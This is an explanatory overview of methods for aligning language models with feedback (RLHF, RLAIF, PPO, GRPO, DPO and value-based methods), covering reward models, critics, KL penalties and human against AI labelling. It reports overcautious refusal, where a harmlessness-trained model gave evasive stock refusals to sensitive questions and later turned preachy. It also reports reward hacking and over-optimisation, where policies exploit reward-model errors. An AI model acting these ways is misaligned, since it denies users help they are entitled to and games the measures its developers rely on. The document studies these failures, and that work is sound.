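# Reinforcement learning and preference methods for aligning language models: PPO, GRPO, DPO, RLAIF and value-based methods compared

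## What are the parts of a feedback pipeline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers, and a separate network learns to predict which one they would pick. The language model is then trained further to make answers that the network scores highly more likely. This last step uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of RLHF to two papers from 2011. Early applications were simulated robots and Atari games, and the technique became famous with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

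Many variants of RLHF have followed, and their names refer to different parts of the pipeline. RLHF and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) differ in who judges the answers. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are procedures for updating the model using these judgements. A developer can combine AI judges with PPO, or human judges with DPO. All these methods are built from a small set of parts, nearly all of which are in the original RLHF pipeline.

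Developers ask people for judgements because nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward in advance. If the reward doesn't capture the designer's goal, the agent can exploit it, which is called reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues describe some agents that collect intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Developers can avoid the formula by showing the model examples of good behaviour, but a model that imitates its teachers has trouble doing better than they do, and writing an answer is much more work than comparing two.

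### A language model as a policy

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product over its $T$ tokens:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written. Reinforcement learning has a general word for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, *policy*, and here the policy is the language model itself. Such products shrink quickly (50 tokens at a probability of 0.9 each give a response with a probability of about 0.5%), so the mathematics of training nearly always works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum.

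Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). This training produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, gave Bush's name and his dates in office and stopped.

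Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step in turning a pretrained model into one that answers prompts. People, or now often other language models, write good responses to a set of prompts. The model trains on these demonstrations with the same next-token loss as in pretraining, but the loss skips the prompt tokens so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. SFT raises the probability of each response token in the dataset, but the data includes no bad responses and no information about how two complete responses compare.

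### One prompt through three stages

Zeng and colleagues give the example of a student who asks how to reply to a professor's email about an overdue assignment. One answer recommends a polite acknowledgement with a reason and a new date, and includes a draft. The other tells the student to use a busy schedule as an excuse, and adds that professors have to put up with it.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT using what became the standard pipeline. The student's question would pass through it as follows.

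In the first stage, a hired labeller writes an answer like the polite one. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on this answer and on demonstrations for other prompts. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this stage.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the question and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, for prompts from a set of 33,000. Each preference pair has one chosen answer (the polite one) and one rejected answer. A second network, the reward model, trains on these pairs to give any prompt and response a single score. It is a language model whose final layer, which would produce token probabilities, is replaced by a layer with one output.

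The third stage needs prompts but no labels. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts. The policy generates a new answer to the student's question, the reward model scores it, and PPO adjusts the policy's weights to make similar answers more likely if the score is good and less likely if it is poor. The cycle then repeats with new answers. For mathematics or code, a verifier (a program that checks the final result or runs tests) can replace the reward model.

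Labellers preferred the output of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and they even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the large GPT-3. Those models date from 2022. Lambert describes more elaborate pipelines from 2026, which train several specialist models and merge them at the end. The separation between judging answers and learning from those judgements has changed less. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a team can test a reward model by itself before using it to train a policy, and can then use it to score any number of answers that no person has read.

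### From comparisons to scores

A labeller's ranking shows which answer is better and leaves open by how much. To get from there to a number, the usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected})=\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is an answer's score, and the function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the polite answer scores 1.5 and the curt one 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that labellers pick the polite answer is about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

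Zeng and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each labeller perceives an answer's underlying score plus some random noise, and picks the answer with the higher total. The formula holds exactly if the noise terms are independent and have a standard Gumbel distribution, which looks like a skewed bell curve. Real labellers may not behave this way, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation.

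The reward model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over all preference pairs:

$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

For the email pair this comes to 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 1.31, and the correction to the scores would be almost three times as strong. Training therefore corrects the scores most for pairs that the reward model orders wrongly, and very little for pairs it already orders correctly by a wide margin.

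The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to both changes neither the prediction nor the loss. Preferences therefore don't determine the zero point, which may differ between prompts, and a score of 1.5 means little in isolation. Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this by shifting their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged 0.

Disagreement among labellers also limits how accurate a reward model can be. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and its reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time. That is close to the labellers' own rate of agreement, but it leaves many errors for a policy to exploit.

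### The shared objective

The remedy is to reward high scores and charge for change. Policy-gradient pipelines such as InstructGPT's pursue the following objective by trial and error, while DPO starts from its exact mathematical solution:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

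The first term is the average score of the policy's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before feedback training, usually the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses that the policy writes, of $\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. It is zero when the two models are identical and large when the policy often writes text that the reference model would hardly ever produce. (Lambert calls this direction of the divergence "reverse" and Zeng and colleagues call the same formula "forward", so the label alone doesn't identify the formula.) The number β sets the weight of the penalty.

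To see the effect of the KL penalty, suppose that only the two email answers exist, that the polite one scores 1.5 and the other 0.5, and that the reference model writes each half the time. Raising the polite answer's share to 90% lifts the average score from 1.0 to 1.4, with a KL divergence of 0.37. At β = 1 the penalty is also 0.37, which cancels nearly all of the gain. At β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.04, and the optimal policy writes the polite answer more than 99.99% of the time. At β = 10 the penalty would be 3.7, far more than the gain, and the optimal share is only 52.5%.

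If β is too large, the expensive comparisons barely change the policy, and if it is too small, the policy follows the reward model's scores even where they are wrong. Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones, rare tokens repeated because they raise the score, and, at the extreme, text that switches language or stops making sense. The measured reward keeps rising as this happens. This is called over-optimisation, and it differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised policy may earn high scores on new prompts too, but the scores no longer reflect what people want.

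Lambert illustrates over-optimisation with an experiment that Bai and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2022. They split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half and trained a policy against the first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first reward model no longer carried over to the second. A stronger KL penalty reduces the problem but may require more training steps. Lambert considers some over-optimisation unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

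### Rollouts and the source of the data

A rollout is a response that the policy generates during training. For an agent that calls tools over many steps, the whole run is one rollout. Online training uses rollouts, as in the third stage above. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, which may contain responses from quite different models.

*On-policy* is used less consistently. Lambert notes that, strictly, data are on-policy only if exactly the current version of the model generated them. Writers on preference tuning also use the term for answers from an earlier version of the same model, such as the SFT checkpoint before any preference training. A fixed dataset of such answers is offline but, in this looser sense, on-policy. Online runs often don't meet the strict definition either, because generation and weight updates tend to run in parallel on separate processors, and the policy may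 have changed slightly by the time a rollout is used for an update. A workable definition between these two is data from the current policy or one very close to it.

### One action or many

Whether a rollout's score is good depends on the policy's average score for that prompt. A score of 1.2 is above average if the expected reward is 0.8, but below average if it is 2. The expected reward is the baseline, and the reward minus the baseline is the advantage, here +0.4 or −0.8. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO raise or lower the probability of a rollout in proportion to its advantage. Using a separate baseline for each prompt also cancels the arbitrary zero point of the reward model's scores.

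There are two ways to apply this to text. The first treats the whole response as a single action. The model receives a prompt, generates an answer and gets a reward, and the episode ends. Reinforcement learning researchers call this a bandit problem. All tokens in a response then share one advantage. If two answers to the student score 3 and 1, their average of 2 can be the baseline. Every token in the first answer then receives an advantage of +1 and every token in the second receives −1, including tokens that had no effect on the score.

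The alternative, formally called a Markov decision process (MDP), treats each token as a separate action, which the policy takes in a state consisting of the prompt and everything written so far. The reward model still gives only one score, with the last token. To spread credit over the earlier tokens, some methods train a critic, or value model, which predicts from a partly written response how much reward is still to come. If the prediction drops from 1.0 after a neutral opening to 0.4 as the answer turns rude, the tokens where it turns rude can receive a negative advantage of their own.

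A critic is built much like a reward model, and Ouyang and colleagues initialized theirs from the reward model's weights. But the reward model scores finished responses and normally stays fixed during reinforcement learning, whereas the critic predicts the reward the current policy will go on to earn. Each policy update changes what the critic has to predict, so it must keep training alongside the policy.

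InstructGPT mixed the two views. Its environment was a bandit, with one reward per response, but it applied a KL penalty at every token and PPO used predictions from a critic. In other uses of reinforcement learning, the discount factor makes later rewards count for less. Developers usually set it to 1 for language models because the score applies to the whole response, so there is no reason to give early tokens less credit. Lambert suggests that discounting may become relevant again for agents, whose tool calls and web searches are separate decisions with consequences many steps later.

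## Which methods need a reward model or a critic?

Among the methods in common use, only PPO needs a critic. PPO, GRPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out, a simpler relative of GRPO) need a score for every rollout, and whether that requires a reward model depends largely on the task. A verifier can score answers in mathematics, but no program can reliably score a reply to the student's email question, so a reward model normally scores those replies. DPO and its offline variants learn directly from preference data and need neither a reward model nor a critic.

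Training can therefore use a reward model, a critic, both or neither. InstructGPT used both. Training with GRPO on the email question would use a reward model but no critic. Training with PPO on mathematics with a verifier uses a critic but no reward model, which is the setting of *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of how to train critics. GRPO with a verifier uses neither, and nor does DPO.

### Five choices

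A training method combines five choices, and developers can vary most of them separately.

RLHF and RLAIF differ in whether humans or an AI model judges the outputs. When a program judges them, the method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

A reward model or a verifier gives the policy this judgement as a score. DPO instead uses an implicit reward, computed from the policy itself, that depends on how much more likely a response has become since training began. A few methods use preferences directly, without assuming that they reflect an underlying score. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SPO, in which the policy competes against itself for the judge's preference.

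Policy-gradient methods also need a baseline. PPO gets it from a critic, GRPO uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt, and RLOO uses the average of the other responses in the group. ReMax, as described in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025), uses the reward of one extra response, which the policy generates by always picking the most likely token. *EVPO* (2026) treats PPO and GRPO as extremes and switches between a critic and sampled rewards, depending on how well the critic's predictions match the actual rewards. Tether, mentioned in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026), mixes the critic with sampled rewards. DPO has no baseline because it never computes an advantage.

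PPO and GRPO train online, on rollouts from the current policy. DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which needs only a good or bad mark for each response) train offline on a fixed dataset, as *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) explains. Online DPO applies DPO's loss to pairs that the policy has just written, so it needs a judge fast enough to label new pairs during training.

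Finally, training can adjust the policy directly or learn values and derive the policy from them. A value-based method estimates how much reward to expect after each possible next token and then favours the tokens with high estimates. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), for example, learns from a fixed dataset of scored text. PPO's critic also learns values, but PPO uses them only to compute advantages, and the finished model runs without the critic.

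### Ten methods side by side

ORPO (odds ratio preference optimisation) and SimPO (simple preference optimisation), both listed below, are related to DPO but don't use a reference model. ORPO also combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. The entries describe each method's usual form.

| Method | Judge | Reward model | Critic | Reference model | Fresh rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
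| PPO-based RLHF | People | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PPO-based RLAIF | AI model | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GRPO | Often a verifier | Only without a verifier | No, group average | Usually | Yes |
| RLOO | People, AI or verifier | Only without a verifier | No, average of the other responses | Usually | Yes |
| DPO | People or AI | No, implicit reward | No baseline | Yes | No |
| Online DPO | Often AI or a reward model | Optional | No baseline | Yes | Yes |
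| KTO | People or AI | No, implicit reward | No | Yes | No |
| ORPO | People or AI | No | No baseline | No | No |
| SimPO | People or AI | No, implicit reward | No baseline | No | No |
| ILQL (value-based) | Whoever scored the dataset | Optional, to score the dataset | Learns values and derives the policy from them | No KL penalty, but a term that keeps values close to the data | No |

PPO-based RLHF uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. GRPO removes the critic. Also replacing the reward model with a verifier leaves two networks, the same number as in DPO. SimPO and ORPO train with only the policy.

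Policy-gradient methods don't always need a reference model, though the table may suggest they do. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) ran GRPO with the weight of the KL penalty set to zero, which removes the need for a reference model.

RLAIF is marked "usually" under reward model because descriptions of it differ. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes using the AI's judgements to train a reward model, as RLHF does with human judgements. *Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier survey, describes the judging model as connected directly to the model being trained.

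### Confusing names

Developers can freely combine AI feedback with DPO, but surveys often list RLHF, RLAIF and DPO side by side as if they were alternatives. Part of the confusion is that RLHF has a narrow and a broad sense. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts DPO with "traditional RLHF", meaning a pipeline with a reward model and reinforcement learning. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) uses RLHF for any training on human preferences, and describes DPO as a method that developers frequently use within it. Claims that DPO beats RLHF nearly always use the narrow sense. They compare DPO with PPO and a reward model, and don't show whether people or AI models make better judges.

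A "critic-free" method has no critic, but it may still use a reward model. The two are easy to confuse because the networks look alike and the critic is also called a "value model". *PS-PPO* (2026) uses "critic-free RLHF" for pipelines that drop the critic but still get their scores from a reward model. GRPO can take its rewards from a reward model or from fixed rules, as Liu and colleagues point out. Some authors also use the term loosely, as when *Start Classifying* counts DPO among the critic-free alternatives to PPO. DPO does lack a critic, but it computes no advantages and so would have no use for one.

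"Reward-free" is the most slippery of these terms. It usually means that there is no separately trained reward model, and *Conformal Feedback Alignment* (2026) has the more careful wording "reward-model-free". DPO still assumes that every response has a reward and that the Bradley–Terry formula turns differences in reward into preferences. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, gives DPO's implicit reward as

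$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the polite email answer and halved that of the curt one. Their implicit rewards then differ by 0.1 × log 4, or about 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a labeller prefers the polite answer. A DPO-trained policy can therefore score responses much as a reward model would.

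A stricter kind of reward-free method would not assume any underlying score. If scores explain a judge's choices, a judge who usually prefers answer A to B and B to C must also usually prefer A to C. Real preferences can be circular, in which case no set of scores fits them. SPO is meant to handle such cases. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that people judge a response partly by comparing it with what the model could have done instead, so their method models preferences as regret. Regret is normally defined as a shortfall in reward, so their method still relies on reward but changes how preferences relate to it.

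The "zero-reward" category, in which He and colleagues place PPO, GRPO and DPO, has a name that can mislead. It refers to the assumption that every token except the last earns a reward of zero. The acronym SPPO can also mislead because it refers to two different methods. In Li's list of DPO variants, it is a self-play preference method, but in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* it is a method that uses one value estimate for a whole response.

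### How published surveys draw the lines

Srivastava and Aggarwal separate preference-based methods, which they associate with subjective goals such as helpfulness, from verifier-based methods for reasoning. They put PPO-based RLHF, RLAIF and DPO in the first group and GRPO and RLVR in the second. This matches typical use fairly well, but it classifies GRPO by the reward source it is usually paired with. GRPO is an update rule and RLVR describes where the reward comes from, so a single training run can use both, and GRPO can also use a reward model. Similarly, a verifier can label pairs for DPO by marking correct solutions as chosen and incorrect ones as rejected.

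The same survey has a more detailed table that compares 13 methods on 12 properties. The table is useful for its list of properties but unreliable for looking up a particular method. It lists one PPO entry as off-policy, although PPO appears in the text as an example of an on-policy algorithm. It also lists RLVR as having an explicit reward model, although according to the text RLVR relies on verifiers instead.

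Li's study uses OXRL, a software framework with 51 training algorithms, and sorts them into four families: supervised fine-tuning, online reinforcement learning, offline preference optimisation and hybrids. This division helps in planning a training run, because online methods, unlike offline ones, need a system for generating responses during training. The hybrid family is less coherent because it includes both online DPO, which combines a preference loss with fresh rollouts, and ORPO, which combines a preference loss with supervised fine-tuning and needs no rollouts. Both are also among the 20 DPO variants that Li tested.

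Liu and colleagues start from the textbook division between policy-based and value-based learning. It is the clearest of these divisions, but nearly every method in the table is policy-based. They attribute this to the huge number of possible outputs, which makes it impractical to estimate a value for each one. PPO fits both categories to some extent, since it trains a value function to help update the policy.

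*A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) instead separates methods that use explicit reward models with reinforcement learning from "RL-free" methods such as DPO, whose rewards are implicit. Many practitioners would also draw the line between PPO and DPO, but the term "RL-free" implies that DPO is not reinforcement learning, which is disputed.

### Is DPO reinforcement learning?

Surveys of reinforcement learning often include DPO, even though they describe it as a way to avoid reinforcement learning. For example, Srivastava and Aggarwal list DPO among advanced reinforcement learning techniques in their abstract, but in their chapter on DPO they describe it as removing the need for reinforcement learning.

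The argument against calling DPO reinforcement learning is that it fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs with a classification loss. The policy generates no responses during training and gets no feedback on responses outside the dataset. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DPO as "bypassing RL entirely". He et al. call it "RL-free" because it maximises the likelihood of recorded preferences, whereas reinforcement learning maximises expected future reward.

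A method can count as reinforcement learning without using rollouts. ILQL, for example, learns from a fixed dataset, and researchers classify it as offline reinforcement learning with little dispute.

The argument in favour is that DPO starts from the same objective as PPO-based RLHF, and *VRM* (2026) notes that under specific assumptions it recovers the same kind of solution. Although He and colleagues use the label "RL-free", they also note that DPO's objective, before it is turned into a loss on pairs, matches the one behind GRPO and RLOO with a KL term added.

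*Follow the Winners* (2026) goes further and puts the GRPO and DPO families in a common framework, where they differ in how many responses they compare and in the form of the likelihood. It also cites a result by Wu and colleagues that the gradients are equivalent when GRPO uses groups of two. If the two responses receive different rewards, GRPO's normalisation gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever the size of the gap. The update then makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely, much as DPO does with a preference pair.

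In Li's experiments, a GRPO variant clearly outscored DPO on school mathematics at one model size, which Li takes as partly contradicting this equivalence. That conclusion seems too strong, because the GRPO runs used four fresh rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, while DPO trained on a fixed dataset. Equal gradients for groups of two don't imply equal scores under those conditions. The result is better evidence that the data source or group size can matter.

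The disagreement over whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is mostly about whether the term means a problem or a procedure. DPO addresses a reinforcement learning problem with a supervised procedure, so both sides have a point. The case against calling online DPO reinforcement learning is much weaker, because the policy learns by trial and error even though the loss is still DPO's. The policy writes new responses, a judge compares them, and the policy is updated based on those comparisons.

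## Where does the feedback come from?

Developers can choose the judge and the optimiser separately. *Conformal Feedback Alignment*, for example, uses the same AI-labelled pairs to train a reward model for PPO in some runs and to train the policy directly through DPO in others. The choice of judge matters because judges differ in price and in what they can assess, and because the policy also picks up their mistakes.

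### Human judges

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents without showing them the true reward. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. They could also call the clips equal or impossible to compare. A reward model learned from their answers while the agent kept training, and new clips came from the agent's latest behaviour.

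With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at the driving game Enduro, where labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars. But it never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips using 900 of their own comparisons, which took them less than an hour.

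A contractor needed three to five seconds for each of these labels, and Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 would take about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They included a 10% chance of a random answer in their formula for the labellers' choices, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

Text takes longer to judge, and people often disagree about it. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), labellers comparing summaries of Reddit posts agreed with one another 72% of the time, compared with 50% for random answers. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. This suggests that people often disagree because one of them missed something, although discussion may also just bring opinions into line. An easier remedy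 is to take the majority vote of three labellers, which raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. A screening test favoured people who recognised harmful outputs and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups. The contractors received detailed instructions and could ask questions in a shared chat room. Their rankings amount to roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference pairs.

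The same contractors did most of the evaluation, so InstructGPT might have learned only their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired a second group, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate, and its members agreed with one another slightly more often than the original labellers did (77% against 73%). InstructGPT also invented information less often than GPT-3 (in 21% of cases against 41%) in tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the source text.

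Ouyang and colleagues describe their target as the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, so the labels don't measure what people in general want. The labellers had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the users meant. Their instructions also changed, from putting helpfulness first when labelling training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

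Instructions can cause errors even when labellers follow them perfectly. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic had earlier asked crowdworkers to compare answers for harmlessness. Because a refusal to engage is completely harmless, the resulting model gave stock replies such as "I can't answer that" to sensitive questions, and after one objectionable question it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. Correcting this with human labels would have meant collecting them again.

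### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI replaces human harmlessness labels with a language model's judgements, guided by a short list of written principles. Anthropic used 16 principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose ad hoc for research purposes. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement learning stage.

The supervised stage starts with a model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful. The model answers 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, of which people wrote 42,496 and a language model wrote the rest. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi and the model recommends an app. When told to criticise this answer, the model points out that the hack would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When told to rewrite the answer, it advises against the hack. The model does four rounds of criticism and rewriting per prompt,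 each with a randomly drawn principle. Anthropic then fine-tunes a pretrained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model generates two answers to each prompt. A separate feedback model receives the conversation, the two answers as options A and B, and one principle. One such principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The label comes from the probabilities the feedback model assigns to the two letters. If A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.2, the label is 75% for A. These graded labels worked much better than all-or-nothing ones.

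This gave Anthropic 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness, which it combined with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People therefore still supplied over 40% of the comparisons in the first well-known example of RLAIF. Anthropic trained one reward model on both sets, and the rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting model to be more harmless than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and it was almost never evasive. However, the comparison doesn't cleanly test AI judges against human ones, because Anthropic told the evaluators to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were equally harmless, and the human training labels were collected before that instruction. The evaluators in effect penalized the human-trained models for behavior that labellers had been asked to reward. The experiment does show that editing a principle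 is much easier than relabelling a dataset.

The model's criticisms of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewritten answers were still generally less harmful than the originals. With too much training, the policy became preachy and added stock reassurances to its answers.

### AI labels against human labels

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2023) compared policies trained on human labels with otherwise similar policies trained on AI labels. It covered three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The policies and reward models were small versions of Google's PaLM 2 (size XS), and the judge that produced the AI labels was the large version (size L). For each pair of responses, the judge gave probabilities for "1" and "2", in most setups after writing an assessment of both responses. The policies were trained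 using REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method than PPO, with a learned baseline.

| Measure | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judge's agreement with human labels, best prompt | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Policy trained on human labels | preferred to SFT model 73% of the time | preferred to SFT model 64% of the time | 76% of responses harmless |
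| Policy trained on AI labels | preferred to SFT model 71% of the time | preferred to SFT model 63% of the time | 88% of responses harmless |

The reward models trained on AI labels were worse at predicting human choices, yet the policies trained with them were as good or better. In direct comparisons, human evaluators preferred the policy trained with AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. A reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels is evidently a poor predictor of how good the resulting policy will be.

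Part of the gain over the SFT model came from length. Both trained policies wrote summaries averaging over 160 characters, against 132 for the SFT model, and evaluators may favour longer summaries. After correcting statistically for length, the win rates over the SFT model fell to 59% for the policy trained on AI labels and 61% for the one trained on human labels. The lower rates weaken the evidence that either policy was a large improvement, but they barely change the comparison between the two.

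The judge's choice also sometimes depended on the order of the summaries, a bias that human labellers may not share to the same degree. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the large judge picked the same position both times in 18% of cases, nearly always the first. The smallest judge did so in 56% of cases, nearly always picking the second. Averaging the judgements from both orders cancels much of this bias but requires a second call to the judge.

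Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06, even with two calls, compared with $0.67 for a human label. They used GPT-4's 2023 prices and Google Cloud's rate for human annotation, and left out the cost of training annotators or hiring experts. At those prices, labeling the roughly 92,000 comparisons in the summary dataset would cost about $5,500 with an AI judge and $62,000 with people.

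### Scoring responses without a reward model

Lee and colleagues also tried a variant, direct RLAIF, that trains no reward model. During reinforcement learning, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10. Instead of taking the single most likely rating, the method averages all ten, weighted by the judge's probabilities:

$$s(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i\mid y,x)$$

If a judge assigns a probability of 0.5 to a 7, 0.3 to an 8 and 0.2 to a 9, the score is their weighted average, 7.7. The method then rescales this score to between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward.

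A reward model is trained on responses that the policy wrote before reinforcement learning. As training changes the policy, its new responses look less like those examples, and the reward model's scores become less reliable. A general-purpose judge isn't trained on the policy's earlier responses, so it doesn't go out of date in this way. On summaries, with PaLM 2 XS as the judge in both cases, evaluators preferred direct RLAIF to the SFT model 74% of the time and preferred the version with a reward model to the SFT model 68% of the time. In helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and the trained policy still beat the starting policy 66% of the time.

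The drawback is that the judge must run on every rollout, so Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2, even though it agreed with human labels on summaries only 63% of the time. With a reward model, the judge labels a dataset once, so a developer can use a much larger judge.

### Do AI labels match human ones?

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that a strong judge in 2023 came near to human agreement on clear cases. They compared their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with a rate of 73–77% among people and concluded that it did well. But they had kept only summary pairs on which the human labeller was highly confident, while the human rate covers the unfiltered dataset, including close calls, so the comparison favours the judge.

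The figures are also for PaLM 2, which is several generations old, and a better judge today might not have the same biases. Agreement rose with model size in the 2023 tests, from 63% to 74% to 78%, which gives some reason to expect improvement. But people disagree with one another in a quarter of cases, which limits how closely any judge can match human labels.

Work from 2026 still treats AI labels as noisy. *Conformal Feedback Alignment* gives preference pairs less weight when the answers in them seem unreliable, based partly on how often the model gives similar answers to the same question. Across three models and three datasets, this raised scores by 0.3 to 1.5 points out of 100 with PPO and by 0.5 to 1.6 points with DPO. GPT-4o did the scoring, so these small gains show better agreement with another AI judge rather than with people.

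Another option is to correct a large number of AI labels with a few human ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes recent theoretical work on when this recovers human preferences. Pooling the labels may not be enough, since Lee and colleagues found that a reward model trained on pooled human and AI labels did no better than one trained on human labels alone.

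Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, argue that a reward model trained on a judge's labels can't become better than the judge. Their method needs no new labels. The reward model learns to predict its own average score for each prompt, and treats new rollouts that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%, with consistent gains under GRPO, RLOO and GSPO, another group-based method. The method adds new responses but no outside judgment of them, so it is hard to see how it would correct errors the reward model makes with confidence.

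### Automatic checks

Some tasks, such as mathematics and coding, need no opinion at all, because a verifier can check the result. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) for training on such checks. It keeps the objective of RLHF and replaces the reward model with a checking function:

$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the answer passes the check}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

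where α is a fixed positive number. Tulu 3 maximised this reward with PPO, and also applied it to instructions that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives the same objective with α set to 1 and points to GRPO's strong results in mathematics.

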